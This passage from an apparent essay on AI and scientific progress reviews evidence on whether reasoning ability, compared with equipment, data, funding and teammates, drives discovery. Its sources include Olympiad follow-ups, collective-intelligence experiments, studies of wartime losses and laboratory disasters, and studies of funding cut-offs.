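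The evidence for the model is thin. The 10 per cent is an illustration that nobody has measured. In Liang's simulations, human effort rises in proportion to project size, but he acknowledges that he built this into the assumptions. He also cites a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks and took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, though they believed they had been faster. He attributes the slowdown to how novel the tasks were for the AI. But the tools dated from 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the trial may only show that they were weak. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that AI systems already develop new and better algorithms in theoretical computer science, so people no longer supply all the insight there.

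How better reasoning helps depends on which of the two models is right. If experiments are the bottleneck, a better reasoner helps mainly by needing fewer of them. If insight is the bottleneck, a better reasoner speeds up all the work that was waiting for the next idea. We should be able to tell which bottleneck a particular laboratory has. Good proposals will pile up faster than anyone can test them if the laboratory is limited by experiments, whereas a shortage of insight will leave its robots idle because there is nothing worth testing.

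## Comparing researchers and teams of differing ability

The simplest way to look for an effect of reasoning on discovery is to compare how much people of differing reasoning ability discover. Researchers can swap one AI model for another, but they can't raise a chemist's ability and send her back to the same bench, so these studies compare people who already differ. That exposes the studies to the confounders that troubled the director of the antibiotic institute. Mathematics is a good field to start with because mathematicians need so little equipment that better laboratories can't explain why some of them achieve more.

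### Olympiad contestants in later life

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six pupils, who work on six new problems worth seven points each. Slightly fewer than half of the contestants win a gold, silver or bronze medal. Since everyone gets the same problems, the scores of teenagers from very different school systems can be compared.

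In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, how many mathematical papers each person had published by 2015 and how many citations those papers had received. They also recorded Fields Medals, the most prestigious award in mathematics, and invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, neither of which depends on citation counts. Because they started from the contestants and not from famous mathematicians, their sample includes the many who left the subject, and only about 22 per cent of the contestants earned a doctorate in it.

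The average score was 16 points out of 42. After allowing for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more papers and 4.3 per cent more citations. At the average score, the elasticity is about 0.4 for papers and 0.7 for citations, though a different marking scheme would give different figures. A perfect score, 26 points above the average, corresponds to about twice as many papers and three times as many citations. These numbers are rough, partly because many contestants never published, so Agarwal and Gaule had to add one to everybody's count before taking logarithms.

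A doubling would meet the standard suggested earlier for the strong claim if papers were discoveries and ability were the cause. But the comparison doesn't hold the rest of a contestant's career fixed. In *Invisible geniuses* (2018), an earlier summary of the research, Agarwal and Gaulé explain that high scorers more often became mathematicians, and that those who did were also more productive than lower scorers in the profession. If a high score helped someone into a leading department, the good supervision there is a mediator, so its benefits are part of the total effect.

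The differences are largest for the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had earned doctorates in mathematics with 9,049 people who had earned theirs at ten leading departments. The gold medallists published more and received more citations, and they were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, even though the comparison group was already very able. That ratio is imprecise because only about 0.2 per cent of all the contestants, or roughly nine people, won a Fields Medal. One winner more or fewer among the gold medallists would change the ratio by at least five.

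Fields Medals are also a poor measure of the rate of discovery, because at most four mathematicians win one every four years. If every mathematician became twice as good, the number of medals would stay the same. The fifty-fold ratio reflects who tends to come first, which may take only a small lead. Without the medalist, another mathematician might have proved the same theorem a few years later.

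The Olympiad medal itself does not seem to have made the difference, for example by impressing the people who decide on university places. Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who just got a medal with those who just missed one and found no difference in lifetime performance. Medals depend only on total points, so the two groups were almost equally good, and the medalists would have done better later if the medal itself had helped.

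This check addresses the effect of winning, but not the reasons some teenagers scored higher. Agarwal and Gaule say that their measure reflects practice as well as innate ability. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, had a perfect score at the 1982 Olympiad, but he had also trained in special Russian schools from an early age. Training is the smaller problem for measuring the return to reasoning, because it can improve the reasoning itself. Enthusiasm is a more serious problem, because a teenager who loves mathematics will practise more before the contest and may work longer hours for decades afterwards. The data can't separate the effect of those extra hours from the effect of better thinking.

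The contest also tests only part of what a researcher does. Its problems have known solutions, and contestants work alone for a few hours without a library. They don't have to decide which questions are worth asking. Luck on the day adds noise to the scores, so they correlate less strongly with later work than true ability would.

### What the same score is worth in a poorer country

Mathematicians need more than ability to do well. Agarwal and Gaule found that among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries produced about 29 per cent fewer papers and received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those from rich countries. The published figures are 34 and 56 per cent, but these are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls.

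Dividing these gaps by the gain per point converts them into points. Coming from a low-income country reduced a contestant's later output by about as much as scoring 12 points lower. A contestant from a low-income country who scored 36 could expect to publish about as much as one from a high-income country who scored 24. The gap appeared throughout the range of scores, including among the top scorers.

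Much of the gap opens at the doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries, 26 per cent of whom did. According to Agarwal and Gaulé, contestants from poorer countries less often took a doctorate at home, where mathematical research and training were often weak, and they didn't make up for this by going abroad more. Medallists from the poorest countries also weren't noticeably more common in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

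The gap may have other explanations. A medal may be worth more to a pupil with few other routes to a good university, so pupils in poor countries may train harder for the contest. Their scores would then overstate their ability. Contestants from low-income countries did score about three points higher than those from rich countries. But rich countries probably have better training camps, which would bias the comparison the other way. Some contestants may also have preferred better-paid work. The gap is therefore a rough measure of the effect of factors other than ability, and part of it may reflect differences in ability.

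However, the comparison leaves out everyone whom poverty kept from competing in the Olympiad. High-income countries had about 15 per cent of the world's population but 64 per cent of the gold medallists.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all the poorer countries had been as productive as equally good contestants from rich countries, contestants overall would have produced 10 per cent more papers and received 17 per cent more citations. By their figures for the value of a point, every contestant would have had to score about four points more to achieve the same gain. So even in a field that needs hardly any equipment, giving talented people a place to work can raise output as much as a fair-sized increase in talent.

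### Precocious children and future inventors

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, starts with younger children than the Olympiad, which picks out a few exceptional people near the end of school. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review of research on scientific talent, describes it as a planned 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in five groups. The researchers found four of the groups by giving children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a test for pupils about to leave high school. Many of these children would have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age, which would have hidden the differences between them. The fifth group consisted of outstanding American graduate students in science and engineering, and it allowed the researchers to check whether their findings also applied to people already pursuing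 scientific careers.

Even within such a select group, SAT scores at 13 predicted achievements more than twenty years later, according to *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, a review of research on the test. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites Lubinski and colleagues' finding that pupils identified in talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the rate of the general population.

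That ratio is similar to the one for Fields Medals but means something quite different. At most 100 per cent of a group can earn doctorates, so the general rate must have been 2 per cent or less, and large ratios are easy to reach when the outcome is that rare. A doctorate is also a qualification, not a discovery. Gifted children often get special teaching, and *Sustained Attention* acknowledges that children of average ability might also do much better with it, although it cites evidence that gifted children gain more from practice.

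Studies of inventors cover a much wider range of people. Agarwal and Gaule summarise a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues (2017) that used scores on a visual and spatial reasoning test from the army's entrance exam. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, but the correlation was fairly weak. In the United States, Bell and colleagues (2019) found that children with higher mathematics scores in third grade (age eight or nine) were more likely to obtain patents as adults. They also found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and that children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as children born in Alabama.

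The tenfold ratio isn't adjusted for ability, whereas the Olympiad study compares contestants with the same score, so the two measure different things. Agarwal and Gaule add that their contestants had already overcome many of the obstacles that keep poor children from becoming good at mathematics.

A large effect on the chance of becoming an inventor can produce only a weak correlation. Suppose that 1 per cent of people become inventors: 1.5 per cent of those who score in the upper half on a test and 0.5 per cent of those in the lower half. People in the upper half are then three times as likely to become inventors, yet the correlation between being in the upper half and being an inventor is only 0.05. Most people in both halves never invent anything, so knowing someone's score hardly helps to predict whether that person will.

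### Why ability seems to matter less among scientists

The correlation between test scores and success depends on how much ability varies in the group studied. Ability varies less among working scientists because universities have already turned away most of the people who would have scored low, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. The weak correlation found among scientists, which people who doubt that intelligence matters much in science often cite, may therefore understate its importance.

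Suppose that ability and research output have a correlation of 0.5 in a broad population where anyone may try research. If we measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, then

output = 0.5 × ability + everything else

The variance of output (the square of its standard deviation) is 1. Ability contributes 0.5², or 0.25, and everything else contributes 0.75. Now suppose a university hires only able people, so that the standard deviation of ability is 40 per cent of what it was. The variance of ability falls to 0.4², or 0.16, of what it was, so ability contributes only 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 to the variance of output. Everything else still contributes 0.75. Ability therefore accounts for 0.04 out of 0.79, or about 5 per cent, of the variance in output, and the correlation between ability and output is the square root of that share, 0.225.

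With r for the original correlation and u for the remaining fraction of the spread, the general formula is

new correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Ability explains a quarter of the differences in output in the population but only a twentieth among the university's staff. In both groups, one more unit of ability brings half a unit of output, and this slope is the return to reasoning. A correlation of 0.225 among scientists is therefore no evidence that better reasoning would increase output only slightly.

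The calculation assumes that the university selects on ability alone. In practice, it also hires for diligence or past results. If applicants can get in by being either very able or very hard-working, the less able staff will tend to be the harder workers. That weakens the correlation further, and this time it also flattens the slope, so a study of the staff would underestimate how much better reasoning increases output. In an extreme case, the more able scientists might seem to produce less.

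Olympiad scores predict a surprising amount about later achievement, given that all the contestants are far above average. This is partly because the hardest problems spread out the contestants' scores. Agarwal and Gaule found that points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. This might mean that extra ability keeps helping even at the very top, which would support the open-ended claim. But restriction of range might also explain the result, because an easy problem that nearly every strong contestant solves can't distinguish between them.

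### Strong and weak members of a team

Most scientists work in teams, and a brilliant member may achieve little if the others can't keep up. The bottleneck question therefore applies to people as well as tasks. When Jones set θ to −1 in his model, he relied on his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor (2019), which estimated θ from how well people did when they worked together.

The test is whether a team's work resembles that of its stronger or its weaker member. Suppose two researchers have strengths of 4 and 1, judged by what each has achieved with other people. The table shows what the averaging formula from Jones's model predicts for their joint work, and how the prediction changes if either researcher's strength doubles.

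| Strengths of the two members | θ = 1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 1 (stronger member doubles) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 and 2 (weaker member doubles) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At θ = 1, doubling the stronger member's ability raises joint output more than doubling the weaker member's. At θ = −1, doubling the stronger member's ability raises joint output by only 11 per cent, while doubling the weaker member's raises it by 67 per cent. With enough teams of different kinds, researchers can find the value of θ that best fits the results. Ahmadpoor and Jones did this for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field.

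If that is right, a genius adds little to an ordinary team unless the genius also takes over what the others do badly.

Jones acknowledges that the study varied people, not machines, though he thinks the same principles apply. That is a considerable step. A strong scientist can rewrite a colleague's weak analysis but can't make a cell culture grow faster, so people may replace one another more easily than thought replaces experiments. The bottlenecks between thought and laboratory work would then be tighter than θ = −1 implies. They could also be looser, if a good reasoner can design experiments that need less slow laboratory work, and we can't determine which from estimates based on human teams.

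Researchers also choose their own co-authors and projects, which can bias the estimate of θ. A professor may keep her best ideas for her best colleagues and write a more modest paper with a new student. The joint paper will then look like the student's other work because the project was modest, not because the student held her back, and the estimate will be too low. Fame can raise the estimate instead. If readers cite a paper because they know the professor's name, it will look like her other work even if the student wrote most of it.

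Studies of patents have the same problem. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of star inventors, found that teams with stars produced patents that were less novel but had a greater technological impact. Stars may steer their colleagues towards familiar technologies, where they know how to make something useful. But companies may also assign stars to important projects in established technologies, which would produce the same pattern even if the stars had no influence. The study controlled for team size, year, industry and several features of the patents, but none of these explains why a particular star joined a particular team.

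To avoid this problem, researchers need teams whose members didn't choose one another. Outside events sometimes break up teams, as when Nazi Germany dismissed many of its scientists. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to teams at random.

### Groups put together at random

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. A single statistical factor, which Woolley and colleagues called collective intelligence, accounted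 for 43 per cent of the variation in scores.

At the end, each group played draughts against a computer. Collective intelligence predicted the results, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlations for the members' average intelligence (0.18) and the cleverest member's intelligence (0.13) were not statistically significant.

The second study is closer to research, because its final task was an architectural design problem modelled on a complex research and development project. Among the 63 people who did the task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. For groups, the correlation with average intelligence was 0.18 and again not significant. That result does not show that individual ability stops mattering when people work together.

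That conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging also restricts the range. When people are put into threes at random, high and low scores partly cancel out, and the groups' averages vary only about 58 per cent as much as individual scores. With 0.33 and 0.58, the formula above gives an expected correlation of 0.20 for groups, close to the 0.18 that Woolley and colleagues found. This assumes that everything else varies as much between groups as between individuals, which may not be quite true. Still, their results are compatible with each point of ability helping a group as much as it helps a person working alone. The samples were also small enough for chance alone to explain the gap between 0.33 and 0.18.

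Woolley and colleagues found that collective intelligence was higher in groups whose members took turns evenly (a correlation of −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns) and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. However, the researchers assigned people to groups at random without controlling how they behaved. People may share a conversation evenly because they are all competent, and one person may dominate because the others have nothing to offer. In such cases, turn-taking would be partly a result of ability rather than a separate explanation for the group's performance.

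Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, disputed the main finding. They ran three studies, with 26, 40 and 40 groups, and reported that members' IQs accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences in collective intelligence between groups. In Woolley's data, the correlation between average intelligence and collective intelligence was 0.15, which means that average intelligence accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences. A gap that large suggests that the two teams weren't measuring the same thing. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, point out that Woolley's tasks included typing a difficult text together and planning a shopping trip, which are not typical measures of intelligence.

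Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined the available studies in *g versus c*. Across 857 groups, collective intelligence had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task. The correlation for average IQ was only 0.06, but this estimate came from five samples with 366 groups, and the range of plausible values ran from −0.08 to 0.20. They also found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the collective factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the correlations reliably.

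Older research on group performance found a larger role for individual ability. Rowe and colleagues cite three earlier meta-analyses in which members' average IQ correlated at 0.28 with their group's performance, with a much narrower range of 0.25 to 0.30. Since averages vary less than individual scores, a correlation of 0.28 across groups is fairly substantial.

A larger analysis by Woolley's team, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a single factor. The way a group collaborated predicted it best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out most of the evidence against a single factor. Their own experiment, with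 85 students in 29 groups, found two factors. Measures of both individual and collective intelligence correlated moderately, at 0.40 to 0.47, with the students' marks for group assignments at university.

The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single collective factor only for well-structured tasks, which have one correct solution. Blanchard's group argues that individual intelligence should matter most for these same tasks, and that the performance of pairs depends equally on ability and confidence, and a little on social sensitivity. Research includes both well-structured tasks, such as finding the error in a proof, and less structured ones, such as agreeing on which of five promising projects to pursue. A brilliant newcomer might therefore improve a laboratory's analysis a good deal but its choice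 of projects much less, especially if the newcomer can't persuade anyone.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and the tests of collective intelligence typically lasted no more than an hour or two. Random assignment removed the problem of self-chosen teams, but the participants had little time to learn from one another. They also had no budget to spend and faced none of the physical bottlenecks of real research, such as waiting for instruments.

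## Separating ability from equipment, data and funding

The volunteers in the laboratory groups had no budget, so none of them could use their ability to win funding. Working scientists routinely do, so the director of the antibiotic institute had to decide whether to compare only laboratories with equal funding. That choice can easily change her answer by a factor of two.

### The same numbers from different causes

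Imagine that somebody has managed to measure scientists' ability, funding and output in convenient units. An extra unit of ability adds 1 unit of output directly. It also brings in half a unit of funding, and each unit of funding adds 2 units of output. The total effect of a unit of ability is therefore

1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

A researcher who compares only scientists with equal funding gets 1. Both figures are correct. The 2 is how much more a scientist would discover if she reasoned better and could raise money because of it, while the 1 is how much more she would discover by reasoning better in the same laboratory on the same budget. The weak and strong claims hold other inputs fixed, so the 1 is the relevant figure for both.

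Now suppose that ability brings in no money. Some departments are rich because of an old endowment, and able people like to work there, so each extra unit of ability still goes with half a unit of funding. The researcher again gets an estimate of 2 without adjusting for funding and 1 after adjusting. But this time the 2 is wrong, because making a scientist abler would add only 1 unit to her output, even if she were free to apply for grants.

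Adjusting for funding can also go wrong. Suppose again that ability brings in money, but that funders also reward promising topics. A unit of promise brings in one unit of funding and also adds one unit of output directly, because promising topics yield more discoveries whatever the budget. If two scientists have equal funding but one has a unit more ability, her topic must be half a unit less promising, or she would have received more money. The comparison then shows an advantage of only 0.5 units of output.

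| Why able scientists have more funding | Difference found without adjusting | Difference found at equal funding | True total effect of ability | True effect with funding fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability wins grants | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rich departments attract able people | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ability and promising topics both win grants | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

No amount of data on ability, funding and output would distinguish the first case from the second, so researchers look for natural experiments.

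### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, studied German and Austrian universities, where several of these causes operated at once. Productive departments attracted star scientists, and good scientists attracted money for laboratories. He could not find consistent records of each department's equipment, so he instead used two disasters, one that removed scientists and another that destroyed buildings.

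In April 1933, the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university scientists. By 1940, universities in Germany and Austria had dismissed 15 per cent of their physicists, 14 per cent of their chemists and 19 per cent of their mathematicians. The losses varied widely, even within a university. Heidelberg dismissed three of its five mathematicians but none of its physicists.

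The second disaster was the Allied bombing campaign. The Allies never listed universities as targets, but their bombers could barely aim at anything smaller than a town. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities. Within a bombed city, chance therefore largely determined which departments lost their buildings.

Waldinger followed 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and measured their output by papers in leading journals. In the 2016 published version, losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. In the earlier version, departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind in 1980, whereas bombed departments had caught up by 1961.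 By 1970, the bombed departments were slightly ahead, perhaps because they had newer laboratories.

The losses of scientists and buildings aren't comparable, so the fourfold difference in their effects doesn't show that scientists matter four times as much. The dismissed physicists made up 15 per cent of the profession, but their work had received 64 per cent of the citations to papers from the years just before the dismissals. In physics, then, losing 10 per cent of the staff meant losing about 43 per cent of the cited work. There is no reason to think the bombing was similarly concentrated on the best laboratories.

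Waldinger's estimate for buildings is also probably too low. Some archives described the damage only in words, which he had to convert into percentages, and errors in that conversion make the effect look smaller than it is. When he used a separate record of damage to each university to correct for them, the estimated fall in output from losing 10 per cent of the buildings rose to 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and was still 0.11 in 1961. The departments had recovered by 1970 on this measure too. In addition, the first observation after the bombing dates from five years after the war, when rebuilding had already begun.

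How long a loss lasts depends mainly on whether anyone replaces what was lost. A laboratory without electricity can do almost nothing, but it recovers on the day the power returns. Governments rebuilt the bombed departments, but they couldn't find Göttingen another physicist as good as Max Born. The lasting damage from the dismissals shows that great scientists are hard to replace, but, as Waldinger points out, it doesn't show that research can do without buildings.

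Departments that had dismissed people were back to normal size by 1980, but the people they hired were less distinguished, especially where the department had lost a star. Before 1933, stars had helped with recruitment. The mathematician David Hilbert helped to bring Born to Göttingen, and Born then helped to bring the experimental physicist James Franck. Losing someone from the top 5 per cent reduced a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for the average dismissal. The scientists who kept their posts did not publish less after their star colleagues had gone. It seems that a star raised a department's output through his own work and by attracting other good people, but not by making his colleagues more productive.

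Some departments lost both scientists and buildings, so their output can help show whether a shortage of one limited the use of the other. In 1950, these departments had published less than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. The extra shortfall was 0.03 standard deviations for the loss of one scientist and 10 per cent of the buildings. Waldinger takes this as a sign that scientists and buildings complement each other a little. But under the bottleneck model, losing both should do less harm than the sum of the separate effects. If a department with twenty chemists and twenty benches loses ten chemists, it can then lose ten benches without much harm. A simpler explanation for the extra shortfall is that departments without their leading figures were slower to get themselves rebuilt. The result is also weak, since it disappears when Waldinger weights papers by citations.

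Bombing seems to have harmed mathematicians about as much as chemists, though the samples for each subject are small. If the main damage had been to apparatus, the chemists should have suffered more. The fires also destroyed professors' private libraries, and losing an office disrupts even work that needs no apparatus. Part of the effect that Waldinger attributes to physical capital may therefore have come from something other than equipment.

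### Equipment that nobody sells

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about lost equipment. They searched news archives and official records for fires, floods, storms, vandalism and technical failures that had damaged laboratories, and sent a questionnaire to about 16,000 scientists asking what they had lost. They excluded accidents that involved casualties among the scientists or were caused by carelessness. This left 102 events between 1980 and 2012, affecting 244 heads of laboratories. They matched each laboratory head with an unaffected scientist elsewhere who worked in the same area and had a similar career and publication record.

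After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18 per cent fewer when papers are weighted by journal influence. Fifteen years later they had barely caught up. The fall was about 28 per cent for papers in the top 5 per cent by citations and 14 per cent for papers in the bottom half.

A fire can destroy scientists' equipment but doesn't reduce their ability to reason, so this is close to an experiment that changes one and not the other. Other results support that interpretation. Colleagues in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage did not publish less, and neither did scientists who lost equipment worth less than $100,000. In most sciences, the first author of a paper does the work and the last author runs the laboratory. The affected scientists appeared less often as last authors but not as first authors, which is hard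 to explain by shock or lost motivation.

The damage depended on what the scientists had lost. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call these specialised capital, meaning equipment and materials that scientists make themselves for a particular line of research. Scientists who lost some of it published about 24 per cent less, weighted by journal, for as long as the study followed them. Those who lost only generic capital, which they could buy from a supplier, soon recovered, and the average fall in their output, about 6 per cent, could have been due to chance. In the oldest laboratories, scientists who lost only generic equipment did better afterwards, because insurance or their university paid for newer machines.

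Baruffaldi and Gaessler use a small model to explain why the scientists don't just build it all again. In simplified form,

growth of specialised capital = share of time spent building × generic capital

output = remaining share of time × value of the topic × (specialised capital)^β

The exponent β measures how much research depends on specialised capital, and it probably differs between fields. A young scientist in a new laboratory spends some years building up this capital and then mostly produces results. After a fire she has to go back to building it up, with older general equipment and fewer working years left, so she never reaches the level she would have reached without the fire.

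Scientists can also change topic after a disaster. Those whose laboratories were older than average did so more often, and their output fell by about 12 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for those in newer laboratories. Some scientists in the older laboratories had apparently stayed with an ageing topic because they had the equipment for it. One ecologist who started a new line of research at 59 called it vastly rewarding.

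These were experienced scientists, mostly at leading institutions, and they could not make up for the loss by reasoning. That counts against the idea that a good thinker can easily compensate for missing equipment. However, they were partly short of time. Someone who thought much faster could redesign a lost instrument sooner, though she couldn't breed fruit flies any faster. The specialised equipment was also a product of earlier reasoning. Baruffaldi and Gaessler stress that it comes from a scientist's effort and vision, and suggest that her ability probably influences how much of it she builds. That makes the equipment a mediator, like a grant in the first example.

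The comparison between specialised and generic losses is less secure than the main result. The disasters struck more or less at random, but scientists chose whether to build their own equipment, and those who did may differ in other ways. Their losses also tended to have a higher monetary value. Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that a laboratory's age is correlated with its head's seniority, contacts and access to funds. They also measure output by papers, and a scientist who turns to an unfamiliar subject may publish less for a while without discovering less.

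Waldinger's bombed departments recovered and these scientists did not, but both results can be right. Most of what the bombs destroyed was probably generic, and generic losses were short-lived in both studies. Also, Waldinger measured whole departments, which can replace their members. If two of a department's ten equally productive scientists lose specialised equipment and then publish a quarter less for the rest of their careers, the department's output falls by only 5 per cent, and it returns to normal once two new people replace them.

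A loss therefore does the most harm when there is no substitute for what was lost. Baruffaldi et al. (2020), in *Fire & mice*, also found that the effect of a fire that interrupted the supply of research mice was particularly strong for scientists who had no substitutes.

### Cutting scientists off from other people's results

Scientists also need to know what others have found. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War split science into two camps. Journals stopped crossing the front lines, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. Some scientists worked in fields where the best recent research had come mostly from their own side, while others had depended on research from the enemy's side.

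Scientists who had depended on foreign research fell behind the others after 1914. They published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less of the work that later earned Nobel nominations. Output fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

In absolute terms, output fell most among the most productive scientists. That would happen even if everybody's output fell by the same percentage, because someone who publishes ten papers a year would lose more papers than someone who publishes two. So the result doesn't establish that able people make better use of new knowledge and suffer more without it, though that might be true. Besides stopping the post, the war ended conferences and friendships, and governments drew some fields into military work more than others.

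### Satellite images and gene sequences

Two more recent studies look at data that already existed but were expensive or restricted. The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share the images. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study that compared three places at two dates needed six images, so the price cut alone reduced its bill from $26,400 to $15,000.

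*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compared parts of the world that had many good Landsat images by 1985 with parts that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Research on the environment was growing anyway, but cheaper access should matter more where more good images were available. After 1995, the number of Landsat papers per year about well-covered areas roughly tripled relative to poorly covered ones, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. Highly cited papers were very rare to begin with, so the sixfold figure is a large ratio of small numbers.

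Nagaraj and colleagues found that after the price of satellite images fell in 1995, research using them grew fastest among scientists outside the top 50 universities and in poorer countries. Both differences were statistically significant. The newcomers also worked on different questions. One Chinese study used the images to investigate how a parasitic disease spreads through freshwater snails in Sichuan. These results suggest that comparing scientists by their papers could easily mislead. Anyone who judged the newcomers' reasoning by their papers on satellite images in 1990 would have rated it low, but they began to publish such papers once the price fell. Olympiad contestants from poorer countries had similarly lagged behind equally good contestants from rich ones.

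The study covers one dataset and counts papers that mention Landsat. Some of the researchers would probably have written about something else if the images had remained expensive, so the total amount of science must have grown by less than Landsat science did.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, examined a similar barrier in genetics. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for anything they wanted to sell. Everyone knew the restrictions would end soon, because the public project was going to sequence the same genes by 2003 and release the data for free.

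By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Diagnostic tests used 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting. A gene's appeal to researchers is a confounder here, like an endowment or a promising topic.

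Williams dealt with this by comparing Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research interest in a gene didn't predict the year. The genes that became free in 2002 attracted more papers that year, and the others caught up in 2003. But scientists had still linked fewer of the later genes to a disease or other trait, a gap consistent with the permanent loss of a year of research. Across her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

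As with the satellite images, some researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others, in which case science as a whole lost less. Williams also notes that competition from Celera may have sped up the public project, so her estimate doesn't capture the company's overall effect. But the sequences already existed, and most academic work on them was free. If fees and licences could still reduce research by a fifth or more, a shortage of data can limit discovery even when researchers have enough ideas.

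### Applicants on either side of the line

Researchers can estimate the effect of funding by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. A panel scores a few hundred applications and funds the best until the budget runs out. The last applicant funded and the first rejected may differ by a fraction of a point, which depends on little more than a reviewer's mood. On average, applicants just above the line should be as able, well trained and ambitious as those just below it, so if their later output differs, the grant is the likely cause.

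Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used this idea to study applications to the US National Institutes of Health. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one more paper over the next five years, a 7 per cent increase. Waldinger describes the effect on these borderline recipients as limited.

Scientists who miss one grant apply for another, and as Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out, this makes the effect of any single grant look small. The 7 per cent therefore doesn't show that biomedical research hardly needs money. Suppose that the unsuccessful applicants found three-quarters of the money elsewhere. The winners would then have had only about $425,000 more to spend, and the 7 per cent would be the effect of that sum, not of $1.7 million. A scientist who loses her fly strains in a laboratory fire has no second supplier,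 which may be why fires do more lasting harm than failed grant applications.

The method also applies only to people near the funding cutoff. The best applicants are never close to rejection, so the comparison can't show what they would do with less money, or what the weakest would do with more. The terms of a grant also seem to matter. Waldinger cites research finding that grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, made scientists more likely to publish high-impact papers. By contrast, studies of general increases in university funding found that they led to more papers but not better ones.

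Cut-off studies hold ability constant, so they can't measure the return to reasoning directly, but they can supply a missing part of the calculation. In the first example, each unit of funding added 2 units of output. If a researcher knew that figure from a cut-off study, and knew from other evidence that a unit of ability brings in half a unit of funding, she could subtract 0.5 × 2 from the total effect of 2 to get the direct effect of 1. In practice, the effect of ability on funding is harder to find, because she would need to change people's ability and see how much more money they raised. She would have to do the same for equipment, data, colleagues and everything else that ability attracts.

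### What leaves with a scientist

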